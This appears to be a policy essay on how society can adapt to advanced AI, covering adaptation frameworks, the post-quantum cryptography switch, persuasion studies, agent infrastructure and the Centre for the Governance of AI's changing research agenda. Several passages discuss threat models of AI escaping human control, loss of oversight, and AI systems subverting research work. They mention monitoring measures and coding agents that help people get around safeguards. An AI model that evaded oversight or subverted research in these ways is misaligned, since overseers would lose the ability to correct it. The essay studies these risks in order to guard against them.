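A measure's category depends on which step it interrupts, not on when somebody takes it. A hospital's backup generator is a remedy, even if the hospital installs it long before any attack, because it limits the damage after the power fails.

### Election manipulation and cyberterrorism

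In the paper's election example, someone uses AI to impersonate politicians or send tailored disinformation to individual voters. The initial harm is that voters believe something false, such as the wrong date for voting. The impact is an election result that doesn't reflect what voters want, and perhaps instability if people stop trusting elections.

To avoid election interference, governments can make it a crime, within the limits of free speech, and social media companies can ask for proof that a human is opening each account. Defenses include public awareness campaigns, labels on AI-generated content, and records of where a photo came from and how it was edited. In extreme cases, with strong evidence, a government could rerun the election, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done for other reasons.

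Some of these measures could backfire or be hard to use. If people learn that fakes are common, a politician can more easily dismiss a real recording as fake, a problem known as the "liar's dividend". Records of a photo's origin avoid some of this risk because they help people confirm what is real. Election reruns are hard to apply to persuasion because nobody can count the votes that a fake video changed. When Berlin repeated part of its 2021 vote after some polling stations ran out of ballots, officials could trace the shortages to particular places.

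The cyberterrorism case assumes that AI lets a small group attack a power grid or another vital system. Without AI's help, state-level attackers have already cut off electricity in Ukrainian cities and damaged Iran's nuclear program. The proposed avoidance measures are international agreements for catching and prosecuting cyberterrorists, and better detection of intruders. The defenses are AI that finds and patches flaws, and networks for sharing information about attacks. As remedies, hospitals can have backup power, cities can rehearse restarting the grid, and compensation schemes can spread the cost.

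Prosecution is probably the weakest of these measures. The paper focuses on terrorists partly because they may fear retaliation less than governments do. Patching helps only if defenders find and repair flaws fast enough, as Garfinkel and Dafoe's model implies. Backup power works regardless of who attacks or which flaw they use, and it also works during outages caused by storms.

### Loss of control to AI decision-makers

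In the third case, there is no attacker. Companies, governments and armies hand decisions over to AI because it seems to make them better or more cheaply. The paper connects this to value erosion, the idea from Dafoe's 2018 agenda that competition can wear away what people care about. Reliance on AI can also lead to more reliance, since people may need a second AI system to audit the first if its work becomes too complex for them to check.

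Here the initial harm is that AI makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale and no one can oversee them properly. This may do no damage for a while, but AI could sometimes make much worse decisions than a person would, even if its decisions are better on average. People might also lose the ability to manage without AI, and in the worst case humanity could permanently lose control to systems with harmful goals.

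A made-up example shows how AI could reduce the average number of failures while making it more likely that many institutions fail at once. Suppose each of 100 banks has a 2 percent chance a year of making a ruinous lending decision, independently of the others. About two fail each year. If they all switch to the same AI model, which has a 1 percent chance a year of making a ruinous mistake everywhere at once, the average falls to one failure a year. But about once a century, all 100 banks fail together. A regulator that examined one bank at a time would see each bank's risk halve and miss the risk of them all failing together.

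To avoid loss of control, Bernardi and colleagues suggest limiting automation in some high-stakes industries and government roles until AI systems have proved trustworthy, much as drug companies must run trials before selling a drug. A drug trial may be too static a model, since the danger from a bank's software, for example, depends on how many other banks use it. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) recommends continuous monitoring instead of one-time certification.

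The suggested defenses include human approval of certain decisions, protection for whistleblowers, and audits of important AI decisions before anyone acts on them. One precedent for human approval is a 2023 bill in the US Congress to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons by itself. The paper also lists research on making AI systems do what people want, which fits the definition of adaptation poorly because it changes the AI system rather than the society around it.

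As a remedy, government agencies could remove harmful AI systems from powerful positions, somewhat as antitrust agencies undo harmful corporate decisions. Institutions could also pool incident reports to spot failures that no single institution would notice.

Removing an AI system works only if somebody can take over from it. A tax office that had dismissed its human assessors ten years earlier could be unable to collect taxes for months after switching off its AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) calls for preparing for such handovers, because an emergency shutdown of critical infrastructure could itself do great harm. It also finds that there is very little research on managing loss of control incidents, since many people have assumed they would be unmanageable.

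### The adaptation cycle

Society would have to keep choosing new measures as AI changes. The paper describes a cycle of three steps:

1. Identify, forecast and assess the risks.
2. Identify possible responses and compare them.
3. Put the best ones into practice and measure whether they work.

The information for the first step can come from every stage of a model's life. Before training, developers can report how much computing power they plan to use. Before release, they and outside testers can look for dangerous capabilities. After release, usage data can show where people rely on the model, and incident reports can show what has gone wrong. The Societal Resilience Team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), for example, monitors how people deploy the most advanced systems and advises the government on the risks.

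Incident reports are less helpful when AI's part in the harm is indirect. Bernardi and colleagues think this is a much bigger problem with AI than with smoking or climate change, where the causes are simpler and better understood. A partial answer is "agent infrastructure", which GovAI highlighted in its 2025 report and Anderljung helped develop. This means tools outside AI agents that could, for example, link an agent's actions to the user responsible and help detect and remedy harmful actions.

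Comparing responses means considering how much harm they prevent, what they cost and how they affect good uses of AI. Researchers can make these comparisons using models, controlled trials or natural experiments. Sometimes the best response still has to be invented, as engineers invented the airbag.

Even a well-chosen measure may go unused. Countries took decades to act on smoking after most people understood its dangers. The paper gives three reasons the same could happen with AI: the people who need to act may not understand the problem, institutions may lack money or skill, and countries may fail to coordinate. Delay can be especially harmful if the damage is hard to reverse. For example, adapting to the first stages of labor automation may be much easier than dealing with the unrest that could follow mass unemployment.

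The paper defines resilience as a society's capacity to carry out this cycle. A country with excellent spam filters isn't resilient in this sense if it couldn't recognize and respond to the next threat. Other researchers use the word for the ability to withstand or recover from a shock. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) welcomes the growing interest in resilience but warns that the term could become an empty buzzword.

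### Advice for governments, companies and others

Most of the paper's nine recommendations need several groups to act. Governments have the most to do. They should pay for research that measures and predicts AI risks, set up incident reporting, protect whistleblowers, and consider outlawing some harmful uses of AI. They should also cooperate with one another on testing and encourage companies to build defensive AI.

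"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" recommends that AI companies test their models with governments and independent experts, and release them in stages so that others have time to prepare. Staged release slows diffusion, so it isn't adaptation by the paper's definition. Its inclusion among the recommendations shows how much adaptation may depend on the controls it is meant to complement.

Companies can also give defenders an advantage by letting them use the best models first. If widely available models lag behind by six months, a security team with early access has six months to find and fix flaws before anyone else can use similarly capable models to find them.

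Outside government and industry, academics should improve risk assessment methods, nonprofits can pilot incident reporting, and teachers and journalists should explain what AI can do. Philanthropists could help fund new organizations, including some that would look for society's weak points before attackers do.

The paper's nine recommendations suit misuse much better than they suit its third case, in which companies face pressure to automate their decisions because their competitors have. Reporting and testing would help with both, but none of the recommendations would directly reduce that pressure.

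### Structural harms

Bernardi and colleagues intended the framework to cover structural harms. They note that other writers on "defense" concentrate on misuse, whereas they also want to address unintended harm from systemic effects. The chain covers such harm because it includes a use of AI but doesn't require a malicious user. For example, a law that limits automation for every company in an industry counts as avoidance, and it is also the kind of collective rule that Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommended.

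*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) also gives a good reason to concentrate on the later steps. It traces how several kinds of AI disaster could happen, and concludes that early measures against a gradual loss of control are difficult because people want AI that is good at many tasks. So most of the work would have to go into managing how society adopts AI and making sure people can still meet their needs.

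However, avoidance loses its main advantage when the harm and the benefit come from the same use of AI. A fraud law can stop a scammer without stopping an honest salesperson who uses the same model. But when a company automates its accounts department, the same use of AI makes accounting cheaper and puts the accountants out of work. A rule against that use would also give up the cheaper accounting, whereas adaptation was supposed to preserve such benefits.

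Defense and remedy still make sense for job losses. Workers could train for other jobs before the layoffs, and unemployment insurance could support them afterward. Bengio and colleagues suggest similar policies but group them by whether they help society resist a shock, absorb it, recover from it or adapt to later ones. That grouping is easier to apply to job losses because nobody has to decide which use of AI was harmful.

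The framework fits nuclear deterrence less well. A country might strike first merely because it fears what a rival's AI could do, as Zwetsloot and Dafoe warned, in which case there may be no harmful use of AI to prevent. Better communication between governments might count as a defense, but remedies could do little after a nuclear war.

The chain also runs in one direction, while structural harms often reinforce themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which cites Bernardi's work, distinguishes discrete harms from effects that cascade through society. One such cascade hit the US stock market on May 6, 2010, when a large sell order set off further selling by trading programs. Shares lost almost $1 trillion in value and rebounded within half an hour. Nobody had to intend a crash, since falling prices led to sales that pushed prices down further.

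People also change their behavior in response to a measure. In *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, Paz (2025) argues that rules based on fixed categories of AI risk often move harm elsewhere or hide it, because companies learn to satisfy the rule without changing much else. Suppose a law requires a person to approve every loan that an AI system recommends. A bank could comply by giving one employee 1,000 loans to approve in an eight-hour day, which leaves less than 29 seconds for each. The defense would formally be in place, but the AI would still be making the decisions.

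A remedy for one harm can contribute to another. If AI takes most jobs, the government could tax the owners of AI and support everyone else. But Kulveit and colleagues point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes. They would be less poor but would also have less influence over the government. This is a reason to strengthen the political rights of people without work while supporting them, not a good argument against supporting them. Someone who applied the avoid-defend-remedy scheme only to unemployment would miss that need.

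The cycle is also vulnerable because it relies on officials, researchers and journalists who can recognize a problem and get something done about it. Kulveit and colleagues warn that a gradual loss of human influence could weaken society's usual ways of correcting course. That weakening would be a loss of resilience as Bernardi and colleagues define it, so the harm itself would make adaptation harder.

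One alternative is to assess a whole society without starting from a particular chain of events. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose indicators of how vulnerable a country is, how well it could cope with a sudden shock, and what it is doing to reduce risks over the longer term. They tried the framework on Australia, but only for cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks, so it is untested on structural harms. They also found it hard to tell whether Australia was resilient enough, because they had no agreed standard and no comparable scores for other countries.

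For structural harms, the three categories seem most useful as a checklist for one part of a larger problem, after someone has worked out how the parts affect each other. The cycle would also need different evidence. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mostly by AI. These figures could reveal problems that incident reports would miss, since each decision might look reasonable on its own. At a smaller scale, a hospital that uses AI to decide which patients to treat first could require a doctor's approval and check every year whether its staff can still do the job without the system.

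## What recent evidence says about adapting in time

Most adaptation measures take months or years to put in place. Whether they are ready in time depends largely on how long a dangerous capability takes to spread from a few developers to many people.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at CSET and a former member of OpenAI's board, calls this interval an "adaptation buffer". In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she rejects the common conclusion that only strict nonproliferation can prevent terrorists from using AI to hack a power grid or make a biological weapon, though she accepts that AI could help them do so and that a single attack could be catastrophic. Under strict nonproliferation, governments would track advanced chips, and developers would lock away dangerous models and train them to refuse harmful requests, all indefinitely.

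Toner's main reason is that the cost of building the best model keeps rising while the cost of matching any given model falls. A rule about the best models only has to cover the few companies that can afford to build them, but a rule about a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people every year. She asks readers to imagine that making a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium, until the traces in a large plot of land were enough. Inspectors would have to watch more and more people, with less and less success. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* adds that actual nuclear nonproliferation has needed decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, although enriched uranium is a physical bottleneck that governments can control.

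A simple formula, which isn't Toner's, shows how much time falling costs might leave. If a capability costs *C* when it first appears, attackers can afford *B*, and the cost falls by a factor of *r* each year, it reaches them after

*T* = log(*C*/*B*) / log(*r*) years

If a $100 million capability gets ten times cheaper each year, attackers with $100,000 can afford it in three years, compared with ten if its cost halves each year. Toner counts the buffer from an earlier point, when researchers can clearly see a capability coming. If they see it *F* years before it appears, defenders have *F* + *T* years, and the slowest essential defense has to take less time than that.

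She therefore wants better forecasts, which increase *F*, and limited measures to delay the spread of a capability, which increase *T*. She approves of companies keeping their newest models private for months or years before anyone releases an open equivalent, and of trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons. In 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for models that help novices create known pathogens.

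The formula assumes that costs fall smoothly. If someone steals a model, *T* could drop to almost zero. Toner also warns that somebody might find a technique that makes existing models much better at hacking, leaving defenders no buffer.

### Engineered pandemics

The case for stricter control is strongest for harms that defenders can't contain once an attack succeeds. A software company can send a repair to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine has to be developed, tested, manufactured and injected. Scientists published the genome of the Covid-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorized the first fully tested vaccine that December, which was extraordinarily fast. International health bodies now aim for 100 days. If an engineered virus started with 100 cases and infections doubled weekly, there would be about two million new infections a week by day 100.

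Partial protection also helps less against such attacks. A filter that stops 90 percent of scam emails prevents most of the losses. But if ten groups each try to start a pandemic and defenses have a 90 percent chance of stopping each one, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65 percent.

This is a good argument for keeping the capability scarce for longer, but the scarcity can't be permanent, because the cost of matching a biology model falls as it does for any other model. Toner's suggestions include screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment, and developing vaccines and drugs that work against many pathogens. She calls them a sketch by someone who isn't a biosecurity expert. Screening seems especially useful because an attacker with an excellent model still needs physical materials. Protective equipment works before anyone has identified the virus, so a country can buy it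 in advance.

The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want to delay open releases by a year or two, which she supports. That delay could help a lot with pandemics if governments use it to build defenses.

### The switch to post-quantum cryptography

In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that they had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. They restricted access to the findings, kept their methods secret, and said they were strengthening the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop such attacks. In July, Anthropic had publicly described new attacks in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*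 (2026), but those attacks affected no systems in use.

Replacing the vulnerable cryptography counts as adaptation in the sense of *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, but secrecy and safeguards don't, because they slow diffusion. The two companies used secrecy and safeguards to gain time for the replacement, much as Toner recommends, and moved the deadline for their own switch from several years away to the first half of 2027.

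They could move quickly because the replacement already existed. Researchers had developed post-quantum cryptography to resist quantum computers, which could one day break the methods most of the internet relied on. The new standards use different mathematics and don't have the newly found weaknesses. Cloudflare (2026), whose network handles traffic for many websites, had worked on the switch for almost a decade and moved its deadline from 2029 to 2027. In *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed a faster switch. Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green in July, who thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world was already changing its algorithms.

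Progress on post-quantum security has been uneven. A secure connection to a website needs a secret key that the two sides agree on and a certificate that proves the website is genuine. According to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade* (2026), 73 percent of human connections to Cloudflare use post-quantum protection for the key, but those connections still use older certificates.

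Starting with the keys makes sense. The NSA (2026), the American signals intelligence agency, warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to read when they become able to. A forged certificate, on the other hand, is useful only while computers still accept it. The cryptographer Michele Mosca has a rule for the first danger: there is a problem if

*x* + *y* > *z*

where *x* is how long information must stay secret, *y* is how long the switch will take, and *z* is how long until somebody can break the old method. Suppose a hospital's records must stay secret for ten years, its switch takes five, and the break comes in twelve. Records that it sends with the old method after the second year will become readable too soon, although the hospital finishes the switch seven years before the break.

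Equipment is harder to update than websites. The NSA warned that some devices' built-in cryptography may be impossible to update after purchase, so their owners may have to replace the hardware. It told the operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up the replacement of vulnerable cryptography immediately, starting by listing everything that depends on it.

Official deadlines are much later than the companies'. In October, the US standards agency NIST published *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). Its timetable disallows the old public-key methods only after 2035, with federal milestones of 2030 for keys and 2031 for signatures, according to EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026). Britain wants its highest-priority systems to switch by the end of 2030, and its cybersecurity agency kept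 that date after learning of the discovery. The agency's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, insisted that the deadlines "aren't optional", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. But he saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the weaknesses.

Outsiders can't judge whether these deadlines are early enough, because neither the companies nor the governments have identified the algorithms or said whether the discovery breaks them or only weakens them. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the public’*, described how speculation grew increasingly dire without these details. The secrecy also makes it harder for an organization to decide which systems to replace first. It may not last, since, as the companies pointed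 out, American labs are not the only ones doing this research.

This case is encouraging for adaptation, but it was unusually favorable because defenders had spent years preparing for quantum computers, and most of that work also helped against AI. Defenders are unlikely to have a finished replacement ready for every dangerous capability.

### Two studies of political persuasion

Persuasive AI has already spread, so society has to adapt to it with little or no buffer left. Two experiments from 2026 suggest very different levels of urgency.

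*AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute and Oxford, compares AI with expert human persuaders. The AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations matter because people may tell a researcher they have changed their minds without acting differently.

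Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla tested a subtler danger in an experiment with 3,160 participants (*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, November 2026). A chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21 points.

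The results are compatible. Hackenburg and colleagues measured how well AI persuades in conversations meant to persuade. In the stealth experiment, the chatbot could try to persuade people only when the policy came up, so it may have had few chances. AI's skill at persuasion is therefore a poor guide to its influence on an election unless one also knows how many people will talk about politics with it, and for how long.

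A small effect could still matter if one company's chatbot had a large audience. Among 50 million users, a shift of 1 percentage point equals 500,000 people changing their minds. But opinions on one economic policy may be easier to move than votes, and other companies' chatbots might push the other way. An eight-week study also can't show what years of exposure would do.

Labels on AI-generated content and records of where a photo came from help people spot fakes, but they would do much less against an accurate argument from a chatbot that is open about its aim. In these findings, open persuasion had by far the larger effect. Limits on undisclosed campaign spending might help more, since someone has to pay to start the chatbot conversations.

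Popular chatbots need audits for covert bias. An auditor can put the same political question to a model thousands of times and compare its answers, which is much easier than detecting a 1-percentage-point shift in a population exposed to many other influences.

### How faster progress affects the time available

In June 2026, the Five Eyes intelligence agencies (of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI-powered cyberattacks on advanced systems may be months rather than years away, according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies warned that organizations had only months to prepare, as Axios reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Unlike the intelligence agencies, AI companies have a commercial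 reason to issue such warnings, because they also sell security tools.

AI capabilities can grow a great deal during a slow defensive project. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR estimated that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase in a year and a hundredfold increase in two. Public models had reached up to 27 hours, so another year at that rate would bring them to about 270, or nearly seven working weeks. These are largely software tasks, and the trend may not hold for other work.

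Faster progress doesn't necessarily shorten the buffer for each capability. If only the leading companies speed up, their competitors take longer to catch up. The buffer shrinks if AI also makes it cheaper to copy what the leaders have done.

Either way, defenders have more to deal with at once. Suppose a country needs a year to build each new defense and can work on only one at a time, while each dangerous capability takes two years to spread. If a new capability appears every year, the country is always ready. If one appears every four months, the third defense comes four months too late, and each later defense falls another eight months behind. Toner was pessimistic about society's chances if several new kinds of misuse arrived within a few years, alongside economic disruption and a possible loss of control over AI. She also doubted that adaptation would work as well against AI systems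 that escape control as against people who misuse AI, because humanity has no experience with such systems.

AI's growing role in AI research could make this worse. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because publishing it could help other developers speed up too. The redactions may slow diffusion, but they also give outsiders less warning of coming advances.

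*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), by Alan Chan of the Centre and colleagues, examines whether automating AI research would advance capabilities faster than safety, and whether people could still oversee the faster research. If AI triples the number of experiments at a company and the same staff review them, each experiment gets a third of the attention. AI could do some of the reviewing, but people would then have to check that its reviews were reliable. The paper proposes tracking how researchers spend their time and how often AI systems subvert the work, among other measures. These could reveal a loss of oversight before it caused an accident.

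In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly but are less inclined to infer fast social change from that progress, arguing that people and organizations will determine how quickly AI's effects occur. They also call societal resilience the most neglected defense against AI's risks.

The slowness of organizations is more reassuring about jobs than about security. If a company takes five years to reorganize its accounts department, its accountants have that long to prepare. But a small gang can start using a new model in an afternoon, and a hospital that takes five years to reorganize its computer security is exposed to attack in the meantime.

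### Building infrastructure for AI agents

Work on some defenses can start before anyone knows exactly which capability will cause trouble. One example is agent infrastructure, which Chan, Anderljung and colleagues describe in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (January 2025). It would support agents from outside, much as secure web connections and payment networks support online shops.

It has three functions. The first is attribution, which connects an agent's actions to the agent, its user or another responsible party. A bank could require an agent to carry an identifier backed by a verified person before letting it move money. Certificates could also show the bank what the agent can do or which tests it has passed.

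The second function is to shape how agents interact with people, websites and each other. A website could give agents a separate channel, which its operator could shut if they misbehaved without locking out human visitors. Another layer could pause an agent until its user approved an expensive purchase. Agents working for different people could use common systems to communicate and make enforceable agreements.

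The third function is to detect and remedy harmful actions. People and agents could report incidents to a shared system, and a rollback could undo some of what an agent had done. For example, if a faulty agent booked 500 hotel rooms instead of five, the hotel could cancel the extra bookings once the system confirmed the error. A rollback can't recover a secret the agent has already emailed to a stranger, so it works best where transactions become final only after a short delay.

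Because criminals won't volunteer to identify their agents, identifiers help against them only if important services turn away agents that lack one and can tell agents from people. Requiring identifiers could exclude legitimate users who have no accepted identity document, or let companies track what everyone's agents do. A bank also has little reason to demand identifiers until many agents have them, and developers have little reason to provide them until banks ask. Governments or large companies may therefore have to move first, preferably before agents depend on less secure arrangements. The switch to post-quantum cryptography shows how long it can take to replace a widely used standard.

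### Measuring a country's readiness

A government also needs to know where its defenses are weakest. In September 2025, Gandhi and colleagues published one way to assess this, the Societal Capacity Assessment Framework. It sorts indicators into vulnerability (such as poor health or heavy reliance on digital services), coping capacity in a sudden shock (such as emergency services) and longer-term adaptive capacity (such as training security staff). Adaptive capacity in this sense is different from the adaptive capacity of workers.

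The framework comes from outside the Centre, from people who worked at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, GitHub, Microsoft and the UK AI Security Institute. They wanted AI companies to consider both a model and the country where people will use it. For instance, a company might set stricter safeguards against hacking where cyber defenses are weak. That would help with local misuse, but an attacker in one country can use a model against a hospital in another.

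Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia, using public data. The table gives some of the indicators.

| Category | Indicator | Australia | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Businesses with 10 or more employees reporting cyberattacks | 30.5% | 19.5% average in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries |
| Vulnerability | Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 2.5 | 4.6 in the OECD |
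| Coping capacity | Disease surveillance and reporting score | 82.2% | 2nd in the world |
| Coping capacity | Health supplies score, including stockpiles | 61.1% | 15th in the world |
| Coping capacity | Developers on GitHub, a software platform | 1.8 million | 19th in the world |

They did not attempt an overall score in this exploratory trial. Their strongest conclusions were that Australia might improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of purchases that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons, its government's cybersecurity, and its supply of security staff. These suggestions are useful, and none depends on predicting exactly what the next AI model will do.

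The indicators are rough at best. The number of developers on GitHub stands in for the number of security professionals, although most developers don't work in security. The health scores come from the Global Health Security Index, whose 2019 edition ranked the United States first in the world for preparedness, before more than a million Americans died of Covid-19. A country can evidently score highly for its plans and laboratories without its government going on to use them well.

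The data also age quickly. The health scores are from 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the cyberattack comparison is from 2022. If a capability spreads within months, an assessment based on figures several years old could miss most of the time a country had to prepare. Indicators such as how fast hospitals install security patches would be more useful if governments collected them monthly, and regular drills could test whether hospitals can still treat patients when their computers fail.

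## How the Centre's priorities changed from 2018 to 2026

The framework for measuring a country's readiness came from outside the Centre, but GovAI planned to do more of its own research on society's defenses in 2026, under the name "AI resilience". Its documents show that theoretical work on structural risks became less prominent, but that the Centre has since put more effort into AI developers and the threats their models pose than into planning how society should adapt.

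### Three statements of priorities

Dafoe's 2018 agenda covered technology, politics and ideal governance, and looked mainly to institutions to prevent extreme risks. When the Centre relaunched as a nonprofit after leaving Oxford, it announced that its mission was unchanged and that its core research would stay "largely the same". It mostly wanted to do more to build up the field, for example with a conference and prizes for students, and to explore giving more policy advice.

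The staff list at the relaunch fits that announcement. Besides Garfinkel and Dafoe, the core team had eight people. Two of them worked on "strategic modelling", which was led by Robert Trager, who co-wrote the paper that modelled when states arm and go to war. Korinek led the work on economics. The announcement did not mention adaptation or resilience.

By 2025 the list of topics looked quite different. GovAI described six main lines of work: risk management at AI companies, threat modeling, US policy, the economics of AI, regulation of the most advanced models, and the governance of AI agents. Strategic modeling was no longer among them. For 2026 the Centre planned to keep investing in its existing work and to expand into four more areas:

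1. AI resilience
2. The use of AI by states, including their armed forces
3. The effects of automating AI research
4. How AI could increase innovation and economic growth

The Centre now also treats slow adoption as a problem worth studying. The fourth area is part of this change, which has little to do with either structure or adaptation. Dafoe concentrated on extreme risks in 2018. In his introduction to the 2025 report, Garfinkel asked both how decision-makers could protect the public and how they could get valuable AI systems developed quickly and adopted widely.

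### Sorting the 2025 outputs

The 2025 report lists 28 publications and 8 other outputs, such as essays and policy submissions. One title is in both lists, so there are 35 different titles. The table puts each title in one category by main subject, judged from the title and any description GovAI gives. As in the 2024 framework, "adaptation" covers measures outside an AI model that reduce the harm from its use.

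| Category | What belongs in it | Titles |
|---|---|---|
| Developer practices and regulation | What AI developers should do, or how governments should regulate them | 10 |
| Threat modeling | How AI could cause a certain kind of harm, or how likely the harm is | 3 |
| Economics | Effects on work, costs, trade or the distribution of income | 8 |
| Adaptation | Measures outside the model that reduce harm from its use | 6 |
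| Other | Everything else, such as opinion surveys and general reviews | 8 |

Some of these classifications are debatable. GovAI classifies a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities as threat modeling, but the table lists it under developer practices because developers would have to follow it. A paper on how the EU's AI Act may require labels on agents' activity is listed under adaptation but could equally be under regulation.

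A broader definition of adaptation would change the counts more. Two of the economics titles are about AI's effects on workers and how the government should respond, and two are about sharing AI's benefits. If all four counted as adaptation, that category would rise to 10 titles, as many as developer practices, and economics would fall to 4. But the Centre had studied labor and income distribution since 2018, so most of the increase would come from relabeling familiar work.

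The count also treats a short essay as equal to a report with dozens of authors, and it includes works on which the Centre's staff were a small minority of contributors. The count is therefore better evidence of what the Centre paid attention to than of how its researchers spent their time.

All six adaptation titles are about AI agents. They cover agent infrastructure, the government's role in providing it, ways for a person to authorize an agent, permissions for agents on websites, labels, and incident analysis. None is about preparing schools, hospitals or elections for AI, and none of the 35 titles contains the word "adaptation" or "resilience". But GovAI wrote that progress on agent infrastructure could "prepare society for the adoption of more advanced agents", which is close to the purpose of the 2024 framework.

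### Results of the resilience plan

At least 13 works from 2026 help show whether the Centre carried out its plan. This count includes work that the Centre's researchers published elsewhere, but excludes reissued papers and the International AI Safety Report. It is probably incomplete because the annual report for 2026 is not yet due.

| Area | Works | Subjects |
|---|---|---|
| State use of AI | 3 | Military adoption, autonomous drones, officials' use of AI |
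| Automated AI research | 2 | How to measure it, and whether it could trigger an intelligence explosion |
| Developer practices | 3 | Anthropic's safety policy, documents that specify how models should behave, assessments that use access to a company's internal systems |
| Threat modeling | 2 | Attacks on the power grid, computer worms |
| Economics | 2 | Workers' ability to adapt, Congress's approach to AI and jobs |
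| Biosecurity | 1 | Coding agents that help people get around safeguards |

The Centre expanded its work to cover governments' use of AI. Steckler (2026), a research scholar at the Centre, argued in a paper for the Carnegie Endowment that the Pentagon should invest in testing AI and preserve meaningful human authority over the use of force. He warned that cutting the Pentagon's testing capacity, or carelessly leaving lethal decisions to machines, could discourage adoption and make conflict more likely. A survey of 185 officials, which the Centre features on its home page, found that most used AI daily for routine tasks, but that doubts about accuracy and security were holding back wider use.

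The Centre also began studying automated AI research. One result was the paper by Chan and colleagues on how to measure it. Anderljung and Greaves, who co-wrote the 2024 adaptation paper, were among the co-authors. A second work, which the legal research organization LawAI lists under September 2026, is about what would happen if automated research triggered an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves so fast that years of progress take months.

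Much less of the work is about resilience. At most 2 of the 13 works qualify, perhaps none on a strict count, and none has the word in its title. The clearest example is an April post in which GovAI warned that coding agents could help people modify or build harmful biological AI tools, and that biosecurity would need to adapt. The other is Manning and Aguirre's study of American workers, which is also about coping with harm. However, a version of the study was already out on January 9, so the new plan is very unlikely to have prompted it, and the plan treats workers' resilience as part of economics.

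The Centre's descriptions of its own work also suggest this. GovAI's website now lists eight focus areas, including the adoption of AI by armed forces and governments. Resilience is not among them, or among the six areas of interest for applicants on GovAI's *Research Scholar* page for 2026. However, both lists include, under threat modeling, the question of how progress in AI and its adoption could help reduce risks. That question was not on the 2025 recruitment page, and it could include work on defenders who use AI.

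In the adaptation paper, Bernardi and colleagues used an attack on a power grid to discuss backup generators and drills for restoring electricity. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?* examines the same danger for a different purpose, to consider how such an attack should affect the assessment of AI models. It estimates that causing $100 billion in damage would require cutting power to about 100 million people for roughly a week, around 10,000 times more disruption than any recorded cyberattack on a grid. The main obstacle seems to be coordinating attacks on dozens or hundreds of targets, which no single technical skill would overcome.

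The report concludes that this scenario is a poor trigger for costly safeguards and that a $10 billion attack may be a more useful threshold. These conclusions help a company decide when its model needs more protection. The report has less information on how quickly a city could get its power back, although an electricity company could use the analysis to decide which equipment to protect first.

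Threat models could support adaptation more directly. In a 2025 report that GovAI highlighted, Luca Righetti estimated that if AI greatly helped science graduates make and use pathogens, the annual chance that a lone attacker causes an epidemic might rise from 0.15 to 1 percent. He estimated that this would cause an expected 12,000 additional deaths a year, which implies about 1.4 million deaths per epidemic. Halving the deaths per epidemic through faster detection and better protective equipment would therefore save as many lives as halving the chance of an epidemic. The report's reviewers gave similar but very uncertain estimates. For 2026, the Centre planned to use its biological risk work to help choose thresholds, which mostly concern developers.

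### What could explain the change

Garfinkel's introduction to the 2025 report is the closest the Centre has come to explaining the change. He wrote that when the Centre began, it was speculative to think AI would transform the world, but that the transformation has now begun and the question is what decision-makers can do about it. This is a reason to give more practical advice, but it does not determine whether the advice should be for developers, regulators or hospitals.

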